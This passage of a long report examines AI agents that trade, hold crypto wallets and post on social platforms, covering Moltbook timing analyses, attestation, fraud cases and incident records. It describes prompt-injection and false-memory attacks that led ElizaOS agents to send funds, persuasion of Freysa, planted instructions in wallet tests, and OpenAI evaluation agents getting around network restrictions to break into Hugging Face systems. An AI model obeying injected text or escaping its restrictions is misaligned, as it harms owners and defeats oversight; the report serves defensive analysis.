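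Each model had only one account in each contest, so luck could explain much of the ranking. Barton and colleagues found that identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart could finish with quite different results, such as a loss of $88 and a gain of $21. They also replayed 416 trading situations from their second fleet on three recent models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. These results make a two-week league table weak evidence for choosing a model, though the replay doesn't prove that the choice never matters, because it covered a short horizon and involved no live trading.

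Azhang has concluded that language models can't make money by themselves and need a sophisticated harness. His company's business is a system for building trading agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, but DXRG's results suggest the same thing. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 other contests, and the median model made a profit in only two.

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web and take several steps before trading. The season had not begun by 27 November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 now plans to focus on models it trains itself, run longer contests and add simple comparison strategies such as buying and holding.

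## Outside measurement: telling an agent's own acts from its owner's

DXRG could match each trade to a prompt and an output because it kept the logs. Most people who follow an agent can see only its posts and its wallet's transactions. An owner who has the account password and the wallet key can post or pay in the agent's name, and outsiders can't tell those acts from the agent's own. Nous Research, an AI company, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, and gives Truth Terminal as an example.

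Owners also have a motive to make their agents look autonomous, because apparent autonomy attracts attention and money. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) mentions a memecoin that rose 1,800% on excitement about Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Li also tries to work out from timing alone which of the forum's agents people were prompting by hand.

### Timing posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style site where only AI agents were allowed to post. Within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the harness that Lobstar Wilde used. OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes an agent at set intervals to go through a checklist.

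Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it would make the intervals less even. The measure of evenness is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean.

Suppose an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours. The mean is 4.2 hours and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.1. Another account has gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 12, 1 and 9 hours. Its mean is 4.5 hours and its standard deviation is 5.0, so its coefficient is about 1.1. Li treats accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

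Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 accounts over two weeks, and 9,838 of them had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, so those that looked human-influenced make up under 10% of all the accounts.

The figures in Li's paper changed a good deal in five days. An earlier version used a shorter period and a lower minimum number of posts.

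| | Version of 7 February | Version of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Posts required | 3 | 5 |
| Looked autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Looked human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Agreement with content and owner signals | Weak | None |

Li attributes the rise in human influence to the longer period and to leaving out the timing of comments. The higher minimum may also have contributed. An account with three posts has only two gaps, and the coefficient for two gaps can't exceed 1 with the formula used in the examples above, or about 1.4 with another common formula. If Li's software used the first formula, no account with three posts could have counted as human-influenced in the earlier version.

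### Uneven timing without a human

An agent can post unevenly even when nobody is prompting it. If it wakes every four hours and posts with the same probability *p* each time, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at three wakings out of four scores 0.5, and one that posts at one in four scores 0.87, which is unclear under Li's scheme. A program that posts at completely random times scores about 1, the threshold for human influence.

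Interruptions raise the score. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours scores 1.4, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though its other gaps were identical. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention discarding the gap caused by the outage.

The schedule may also have changed. Li puts the interval between checks at four hours or more, while *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents checking the site every 30 minutes. Both may be right, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's instructions changed six times in 40 days. An agent that posted at ten four-hour intervals and then at 40 half-hour intervals would score about 1.2.

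Zerhoudi and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that a script working in bursts can have timing as irregular as a person's. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing. Yet the busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person can type, and about a quarter of all the gaps in the group were under a second. Their test included comments and used a lower threshold than Li's, so it doesn't show how many of Li's accounts are misclassified.

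It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit an agent with its owner's words. An owner could write an advertisement into the agent's standing instructions and leave the heartbeat to post versions of it every four hours. The agent would score near zero, as would a simple scheduler publishing posts a person wrote. Timing can at best show when somebody prompted an agent, not who wrote its instructions.

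Li hoped other signals would confirm the timing evidence. In the earlier version they did to some extent, as the share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the least regular. In the later version, neither the owners' profiles nor promotional language in the posts was significantly related to timing. Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of human influence. A simpler possibility is that at least one of them doesn't measure human influence at all. The content measure is also hard to assess, because Li says in one place that a language model analysed all the posts and in another that it analysed none of the extended dataset.

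### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of accounts known to be prompted by people, and so relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. A security breach led Moltbook to reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents came back first.

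Two problems weaken the comparison. The 36.9% matches the earlier version of the paper, but the figure in the later version is 54.8%. More seriously, any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of nearly two days. If Li left those gaps in, returning accounts would score as irregular just because they had returned, which would make the test partly circular.

Every owner had to log in again, so a quick return is evidence of an attentive owner but doesn't show whether the owner prompted any posts. Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous in the first days after the restart, and says this is because heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. This conflicts with the explanation that every owner had to log in again.

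Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li gives times of 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which are about 68 hours apart. But *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports posts on the site until at least 20:53 on 31 January. Elsewhere Li gives a start date of 1 February, which fits both those posts and the 44-hour figure. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that it may still contain errors.

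### Four busy accounts and six viral stories

Timing works better for detecting coordination between accounts. Four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li collected in the first ten days, almost all on 5 February. On 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post, so such close arrivals are hard to attribute to chance.

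A single operator or a shared script is the most likely explanation. However, Li acknowledges that a single operator doesn't fit well with the text of the comments, which was more varied than that of other accounts. The one-third share may not hold for Moltbook as a whole, because Li collected only 11.6% of its roughly 3.86 million comments over the full two weeks. The four accounts' 131,399 collected comments are 3.4% of that total, though the accounts may have written others that Li missed.

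10a Labs, a security research company, found an even cruder example in an account called Hackerclaw, which published 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January with a slogan that included the words "No more humans". Hackerclaw and a similarly named account produced 7,179 spam posts that day. One operator was probably behind both accounts, so it would be a serious mistake to count the posts as 7,179 expressions of hostility from AI agents.

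Li also looked for the first post behind each of six themes that made Moltbook famous. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and crypto promotion all started with accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human post came from an account whose timing was ambiguous. Li couldn't classify the accounts that started the other two themes, claims of a secret language and agents' talk of "my human", but traced the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions.

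Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four first posters were classified, so this could easily happen by chance. If 15.3% of accounts look autonomous, four picked at random would include none of them about 51% of the time (0.847^4).

The paper's other evidence is that the themes faded after the restart, when owners had to reconnect. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the "my human" theme fell more steeply than consciousness, Crustafarianism or crypto, and Li attributes that to a disruption in the platform's suggestions. A theme can therefore fade without any owner withdrawing, and novelty wearing off would have the same effect. Better evidence comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. According to Li, he traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts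 or to posts that never appeared on the site.

### Rival estimates, and asking the owners

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite result in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, estimating that 15–20% of active posters had some human steering and that most of the others were fully autonomous. They relied on posting patterns and profile disclosures, but an owner who wanted an agent to seem independent would be unlikely to disclose steering it. Neither they nor Li had confirmed cases to check their estimates against, so choosing the more careful calculation can't resolve the gap between 15% and 55%.

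Part of the disagreement is about what counts as steering. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 owners and found that 94% had changed their agent's setup, about two-thirds at least weekly. More than 70% had given the agent a persona or material of their own. In a separate set of 11 interviews, one owner had started his agent on food affordability, noticed that its replies were getting repetitive, and broadened its scope to finance. A change like that redirects everything the agent writes but doesn't necessarily change when it posts.

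These owners aren't typical. The researchers invited 285 people whose agents wrote distinctive posts and whose X accounts were traceable, and fewer than a fifth gave usable answers. The sample leaves out owners who had abandoned their agents. One man they interviewed said he "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" as long as the agent earned points on the site. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so they couldn't check how much of the writing was human.

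The posts themselves don't make up for this. Lai and colleagues measured how varied each agent's writing was and found that owners of more varied agents intervened about as often as owners of repetitive ones. But among owners who had made a change, the most recent change was to the model's settings, tools or information sources for 39.4% of those with more varied agents, compared with 5.9% of those with repetitive ones.

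Moltbook's operators also directed the agents. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, an agent that installed Moltbook's add-on fetched a checklist from the company's server each time it checked in, and followed it. An agent could therefore receive new instructions every half hour from a company its owner had never dealt with directly, even if the owner never touched the agent. Steps on the list changed behaviour at once, but general encouragement had little effect. For example, agents commented in huge numbers, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and voting for good contributions was not initially a step on the list. The number of daily posts halved when the company redesigned the list in early March, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed.

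### Who owned the 1.5 million agents

Ownership records can show who is answerable for an agent. At the end of January 2026, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Very few people seem to have had as many as 88 agents. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) linked 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's founder, who had made many of them for testing and maintenance, and only four to the account with the next largest number. Registering an agent took one automated request, with no limit on requests per person, and owners were verified only afterwards. So most of the 1.5 million agents were probably registrations that no owner ever claimed. The number that posted or commented in the two weeks Li studied was less than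 4% of that total.

Wiz describes the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but the ratio doesn't show how closely owners directed their agents. Someone with a thousand agents might never look at them. The ratio does show that 1.5 million was a poor measure of how many agents were taking part.

The breach also means that the name on a post doesn't prove who sent it. The database contained every agent's login keys, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. Wiz changed a live post to demonstrate the problem. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism, crypto and the end of humanity had all appeared before Moltbook closed the last security hole early on 1 February. Moltbook later added a test to keep people out, but 10a Labs found that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model.

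### Proving that nobody else has the keys

Hardware can settle one part of the question in advance. Some processors can seal off an area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program runs without anyone being able to read or alter it, including the administrator of the machine. Nous Research and engineers from Teleport and Flashbots used such a processor for TEE_HEE, an agent that posts on X every 30 minutes and can send and receive ether. The process works like this:

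1. The developers publish the program and load it into the sealed area.
2. The program generates the wallet's private key there and never releases it.
3. It logs in to an email account that has no recovery options and changes the password. It then takes over the X account in the same way, links it to that email address, and removes any phone number, connected app or open session.
4. The processor signs a certificate containing the name of the X account and a fingerprint of the software, which would change if anyone altered the code.
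5. An outsider builds the program from the published code, calculates its fingerprint and compares the two.

This procedure is called remote attestation. A match shows that the published program was running in the sealed area and had taken control of the account. The developers could no longer log in and post as the agent. Followers of an ordinary agent can't rule out that its developers do this.

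The developers still wrote the program and its prompt. If they had included a line of code that published whatever they sent in, the certificate would be just as valid, so the proof is useful only to someone who reads the code. That reader also needs access to everything involved, and Nous Research's description has "TODO" in several places where a file's location should be.

People can also influence a sealed agent from outside. If the agent reads replies on X, its owner can publicly ask it a leading question, and attestation would not prevent that.

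TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the sealed area. The program sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and Nous Research says it trusted OpenRouter to return the real answers. Anyone who could change those answers could have written the posts. Running the model in sealed hardware too would prevent this, but it would cost more and rule out models that their makers offer only as an online service.

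The arrangement has other limits. The operator could switch off the machine at any time, and after seven days the program revealed the account's credentials so that a person could recover it. After that, the original certificate no longer showed that people were locked out. The guarantee also depends on Intel, which made the processor, and on the sealed area withstanding attacks by whoever has the machine, often the person the proof is meant to exclude.

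An owner may have stayed out of an agent's decisions without having a certificate to prove it, so Nous Research's conclusion that an agent without one is "just a sophisticated puppet" doesn't follow. Even a sealed agent might follow a detailed script that its developers wrote.

Exclusive custody proves that an agent's trades are its own, but it also means that no person can move the funds to safety when the agent malfunctions. The seven-day release was a safeguard against the same problem for the X account. Owners could get much of the benefit with less risk by keeping the agent's key in sealed hardware and the money in a smart contract like Ben's, which caps spending and lets the owner withdraw. Outsiders could then check that the agent's program had signed a trade, and the owner could still stop the losses.

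Nous Research suggests that an agent could also sign each post with its private key, so that followers would disregard any post without a valid signature. An owner who kept the account password could still delete posts or add unsigned ones, but could no longer pass off the unsigned posts as the agent's.

### When people do the work of the AI

A company that sells human work as automation can mislead investors, whereas an owner who writes an agent's posts may mislead only its followers. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate in 2018, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any retail site with one tap, and Saniger told investors that it could do so "without human intervention" except in unusual cases.

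In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. According to the office, Saniger raised more than $40 million, bought AI technology and hired data scientists, but the system never completed purchases consistently. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, filed a civil suit alongside the criminal case. Saniger is presumed innocent unless prosecutors prove the charges.

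Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a less extreme figure from 2022, when sources said that people had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions in 2021. The two accounts may be compatible, because prosecutors say that Saniger had engineers build simple bots in autumn 2021 to handle some orders. Bots that follow a fixed script can automate purchases without the AI that investors thought they were paying for.

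Customers received their shoes whether a program or a contractor had filled in the form, so it was hard to tell from the finished orders which had done it. The company's dashboard showed the automation rate, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. Investors had asked him about automation before investing, and he answered with assurances. They could have learned more by choosing a few purchases themselves and asking to see the system's record of each one.

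## Incident records: how outsiders take money from agents

When an outsider takes money from an agent, news reports usually call it a hack. The outsider may have talked the model into paying, planted a false instruction in its prompt, entered the owner's control panel, or attacked the company that holds the keys. A model that is harder to fool helps against the first two methods but not the other two.

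### Freysa: paying to persuade

In Freysa, a public game that opened on 22 November 2024, an agent held a prize pool in ether and had one rule, never to transfer it. Anyone could pay a fee to send the agent a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the pool would win the money. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of each losing player's fee went into the pool. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts, at rising fees, before one won. The winner got the agent to misinterpret the function that approved transfers. If the whole $47,000 came from fees, the players had paid about $67,000, or roughly $139 a message.

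One success in 482 attempts is a weaker defence than it may sound. If an agent refuses each request with a probability of 99.8%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives in at least once in 482 attempts is 1 − 0.998^482, or about 62%. Players who learn from failed attempts will have better odds, and thieves don't usually have to pay for each message.

Only a standing instruction barred Freysa from transferring money, and the software let the model release the whole prize. A hard limit would have made the money safe, but then nobody could have won. Freysa therefore shows that persuasion can work, but it is weak evidence about agents whose owners are trying to protect their money. People kept winning in later rounds, and had taken more than $80,000 in all by the time The Block published *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. Customers also persuaded Claudius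 to give them discounts, though for smaller sums.

### False instructions and false memories

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked agents they had set up on ElizaOS. The framework keeps private keys away from the model, so the model can't reveal them, but it can still request a payment, which the harness will sign.

In the first test, an agent with a wallet read replies on X. One reply asked it to send 0.001 ether to an address, and it did, first on a test network and then with real ether worth about $2. The researchers stopped this attack by putting tags around outside text and telling the model to treat the tagged text as untrusted.

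The tags did not stop a second attack, which used the agent's memory. ElizaOS saved conversations with every user, from every app, in one database and pasted some of them into later prompts. The researchers sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that contained a made-up record of earlier exchanges and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question, and ElizaOS saved the whole message. When another user later asked on X for a payment, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The researchers ran the attack on a test network, so nobody lost money.

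In both attacks, strangers could write text that the agent treated as its owner's wishes, so the failure was in the standing instructions.

Patlan and colleagues then tested four models on simulated crypto tasks. Commands hidden in outside data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model tested. The researchers placed those memories directly in the prompt, so the figure doesn't account for failed attempts to plant them. The models are also old now. Further training cut the success rate of false memories on a small Qwen model from 85.1% to 1.7%, although the tasks were simple and the attacks resembled those in its training.

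An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes 60 scenarios in which a model gathering information came across false claims. One was an advertisement for an investment product that had supposedly returned 8–12% a month for 18 months. Even 8% a month would quadruple an investor's money in that time, which ought to arouse suspicion. Grok 3, a model from early 2025, was vulnerable in 91.7% of the scenarios. Prompting it to check facts reduced this to 46.7%, warning it about sources reduced it to 10%, and doing both reduced it to 3.3%. Newer models may be less vulnerable. Separating commands from data would not help here, because the advertisement contains no command.

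### AIXBT: the owner's control panel

AIXBT is an agent that posts market commentary on X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder allegedly accessed its dashboard at 2:00 am UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two prompts. The agent then transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. Its maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, gave a similar account, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys, which protected the remaining funds but could not recover the ether.

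The intruder sent the commands through the owner's own channel. Marino and Juels call this a command injection, although that term suggests that somebody hid a command in a post or web page. Even a model that ignored all commands from strangers would probably have followed these, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the intruder from the owner.

The first failure was therefore that an intruder could write the agent's instructions, and the remedy is better login security. A hard limit would have been a useful second defence. With a smart contract like Ben's, an intruder in the dashboard could only have made bad trades, provided the dashboard password didn't also let them change the contract.

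Although there are several records, they provide limited evidence about the cause. The AI Incident Database words its account as an allegation, and OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) is an AI-generated summary. The explanation apparently comes from the maintainer, and The Block raised the possibility of a scam. Blockchain data can confirm that the ether moved but can't identify who queued the prompts.

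### Bankr: the company that provides the wallets

Bankr lets people trade crypto by typing requests in plain language, and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. On 19 May 2026 the company announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of these wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to repay the losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the total loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000. Some of that money may have come from other thefts.

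Both outlets cite Yu Xian of the security firm SlowMist for the explanation that the attacker manipulated Grok, the chatbot on X, into producing text that the Bankr bot accepted as a valid order. But in a post that The Merkle reproduces, Yu Xian credits this explanation to a reply from the Bankr bot itself. Unless Bankr's engineers wrote that reply, it is no better evidence than Lobstar Wilde's explanation of its own mistake.

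The explanation is plausible because earlier in 2026 somebody had reportedly got Grok to tell Bankr to launch a token and then withdrew funds from it, but it is incomplete. A message from Grok might authorise a payment from Grok's own wallet, but it's unclear why it would open other people's wallets. The entrepreneur Austen Allred, one of the victims, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggests that the attacker had private keys. Bitcoinist adds that Bankr told affected users to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware. That advice is consistent with stolen keys, but it could also have been a precaution while the company investigated.

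Custody is the most likely point of failure in either case. Bankr's users relied on its system to control which orders could move their money, so a careful mandate would not have protected them.

### Giving an agent tokens to attract buyers

Somebody can profit from a famous agent by creating a token, giving the agent a share and waiting for its followers to buy. They don't have to deceive the agent or break into anything.

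Suppose a promoter creates 100 million tokens. She puts 10 million into an automated pool with $100,000 of her own money, sends 5 million to the agent and keeps 85 million. The price is 1 cent, so the tokens have a paper value of $1 million, and the agent's 5% is worth $50,000 on paper. The agent posts a joke about its new coin. Ignoring fees, the pricing rule from the first example of paper value gives these results:

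1. Followers spend $100,000 and receive 5 million tokens. The price rises to 4 cents, for a paper value of $4 million.
2. The promoter sells 15 million tokens for $150,000, and the price falls to a quarter of a cent.
3. The followers sell their 5 million tokens for $10,000. They have lost $90,000.
4. The promoter withdraws the $40,000 left in the pool.

She put in $100,000 and took out $190,000, for a profit of $90,000, which equals the followers' loss. In practice she would probably sell gradually while people were still buying. The agent still has its 5 million tokens, but the pool it could have sold them into is gone.

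The gift cost her nothing because she had made the tokens herself. She also did not need to trick the model, since the agent really did receive the tokens, its post about them could be accurate, and an agent told to make money has a reason to welcome a gift. Neither a filter for hidden commands nor a spending cap would stop this, because there are no hidden commands to find and no payment to block.

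The creators of LOBSTAR also gave the agent 5% of the supply. The gift alone doesn't show that they profited in this way, but blockchain records of their later trades could. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) says that agents' posts can both entertain and raise a token's price, which makes it hard to tell promotion from an ordinary joke. It also warns that bad actors can gain at the expense of people who buy the tokens.

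The owner's goal and the approval of posts are the weak points here. An owner could have the harness block any post about a token in the agent's wallet. This would not fully solve the problem, because anyone can send tokens to a wallet and then advertise that the famous agent holds them.

*Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) tested a related pattern in a market of AI agents with assigned roles, where some agents launched a token, promoted it and then sold their holdings. A software gate on the agents' wallets intervened most strongly against suspected pump-and-dumps, in which promoters talk up a price and then sell. But it did not block most of the events the researchers had categorised, and it did not cover the agents' messages.

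### Security outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component. Software outside the model should check every action an agent requests against explicit rules, just as an operating system checks whether a program may open a file. The researchers support training models to resist attacks, but they think it is unsafe to rely on training alone. Attackers have repeatedly defeated such defences, first in image classifiers and then in language models. A model may also respond differently to the same request each time.

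The paper proposes three mechanisms:

- *Separating instructions from data* would prevent text on a web page from acting as a command. No current method guarantees this, because a language model reads everything as a single stream of text.
- *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The researchers want software to translate the owner's plain-language wishes into formal rules and verify that the two match.
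- *Information flow control* labels each piece of information with its source and restricts its use. For example, a rule could forbid payments to any address that came from a stranger's message.

The paper analyses eleven attacks on products such as coding agents and chatbots, none of which involved a wallet. Applied to the cases above, the mechanisms would probably have had these effects:

| Case | Separating instructions from data | Least privilege | Information flow control |
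|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Little help, since players were meant to persuade the agent | Would protect the prize but end the game | Would protect the prize but end the game |
| ElizaOS false memory | Would help if saved text counted as data | Would block addresses not on an approved list | Would help if the source label stayed with the memory |
| AIXBT | No help, since the prompts came through the owner's panel | Would limit the loss | No help, for the same reason |
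| Bankr | Might help if the Grok explanation is right | No help against stolen keys that can sign any payment | Might help if the Grok explanation is right |
| Gift of tokens | No help | Would help only if the rules covered posts | Would help only if the rules covered posts |

Least privilege suits payments well, since an amount or a destination address is easy to check. A formal rule for "buy memecoins that are gaining attention" is much harder to write. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably verify that such a rule matches the original instruction, and software will strictly enforce the rule even if it is wrong.

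Tracking sources is difficult for a trading agent that reads social media. Its model combines strangers' posts with prices and the owner's strategy, so a cautious system has to label the resulting trade with all three sources. The agent can then never trade if the rules forbid acting on strangers' text, and the label offers little protection if they allow it. The paper calls this label explosion and treats it as an open problem.

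Most of these protections may still be needed as models improve. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model each operated a wallet on ten tasks, six of which contained a planted instruction. Opus resisted five of the six, and Haiku resisted three. Haiku reported trying to follow two others, but a safety filter blocked its requests. Both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a bridge moves crypto between blockchains), which was blocked by a fixed list of permitted addresses. In a scripted version of the attack, two language-model checkers approved the deposit.

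This test was small, and the models had information that the money wasn't real, which may have made them more cautious. The results suggest that training now stops many attacks but owners still need hard limits for the rest. One drawback of the list is that it would also block a legitimate bridge that nobody had added. Patlan and colleagues see the same drawback for people who often pay new addresses.

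A second objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents used a shared software service to get around network restrictions and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the restrictions were incomplete, because the shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That is fair, but critics could reasonably answer that the restrictions in real systems always have gaps.

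A short smart contract that holds one owner's money is easier to check than a company's whole network, but contracts have faults too. The security firm Halborn (2026) reports that in May an attacker took $1.88 million through an old Transit Finance contract that checked its inputs poorly. An owner who relies on a contract to enforce hard limits therefore has to check its code.

### Why incident records cannot give rates

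Incident records alone can't establish how often outsiders steal from agents, because the rate also depends on how many thefts go unreported and how many agents have money to steal. Suppose a database lists ten thefts in a year. If victims report half of all thefts and 2,000 agents have funded wallets, the annual risk is 1%. If victims report only one theft in 50, the risk to those 2,000 agents is 25%. If they report half but 200,000 agents have funded wallets, the risk is 0.01%.

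Nobody knows what share of thefts victims report. An owner who loses $200 may not notice, and a platform may prefer to repay its customers quietly. Some lists also exclude small losses. Halborn's monthly review, for example, covers only thefts above $1 million, so it would omit a theft of the size reported at Bankr. The number of agents at risk is also uncertain. Public counts of registered agents, such as Moltbook's, don't show it because many agents, even active ones, have no wallet.

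The records also contain errors. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported incidents involving AI agents of all kinds. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted two more, and seven remained unconfirmed.

Theft may also be a small part of what goes wrong. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, as in Lobstar Wilde's case. Typically the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that used a company's live database. The count includes only reported incidents, and victims may be more or less willing to report accidents than thefts.

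Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the supposed cause. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1% without it. A similar test could show whether the Grok explanation for Bankr could work, but not whether it is what happened, because a rebuilt incident can't reveal the company's logs. The 18% to 33% rates apply only once an agent has met the hazard, and nobody has counted how often that happens in ordinary use.

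## Controlled experiments: agents trading with nobody stepping in

Other researchers have used matched comparisons like those of Wang and colleagues to study ordinary buying and selling. They decide in advance what people may tell an agent, let it trade with nobody approving or correcting its deals, and change one thing at a time, such as the model. Most of these markets are simulated, and it is often unclear how well the results apply to real ones.

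### Project Deal: bargaining over colleagues' belongings

The market in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a partial exception, because real goods changed hands. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 of the company's San Francisco employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell, what they wanted and how their agent should bargain. Each employee's answers became their agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted offers on Slack and haggled in plain language. Once trading began, nobody could approve a deal or correct an agent.

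The employees had given up approving trades, but the agents didn't hold any money. Each agent's $100 budget was only a number, and Anthropic settled up with gift cards afterwards.

Anthropic ran the market four times at once with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, but participants didn't learn which run was real until after they had taken a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

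Anthropic compared sales of the same items across runs and estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

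Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different goods. The estimates may also be somewhat high, since they include only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good deals.

DXRG's replays seem to conflict with this, since they showed no measurable difference between recent models. But DXRG's agents swapped tokens with an automated pool, which doesn't negotiate. A stronger model probably helps more when the other side can bargain.

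### Did the people with weaker agents notice?

Anthropic says they didn't. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were also asked to rank their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce.

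The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if 70% of people preferred the results they got with Opus, a survey of 28 people would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time.

The stakes were also low. In the real run each person took part in about 5.4 deals, counting purchases and sales. A weaker agent would have cost its owner roughly $2.50 a deal, or about $14 in total, spread over goods with no fixed price. Few people would notice that. Losing the same 12% or 13% would matter more on a car or a year's supplies, though people might also check those deals more carefully.

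Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining effect was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less. As with DXRG's owners, the numbers in a mandate seem to have mattered more than its tone, although neither study assigned mandates at random.

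The agents also made mistakes that their owners would have caught with a quick check. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another made up a detail about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. The participants were all co-workers, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market adversarial. It says people should not deploy such agents without human sign-off.

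### Magentic Marketplace: fast offers and dishonest sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a larger simulated market for *Magentic Marketplace*, in which 100 customer agents traded with 300 business agents. A customer might want a restaurant that served certain dishes and had outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked for offers and paid for one. The researchers knew what each customer valued, so they could calculate how good the agent's choice was.

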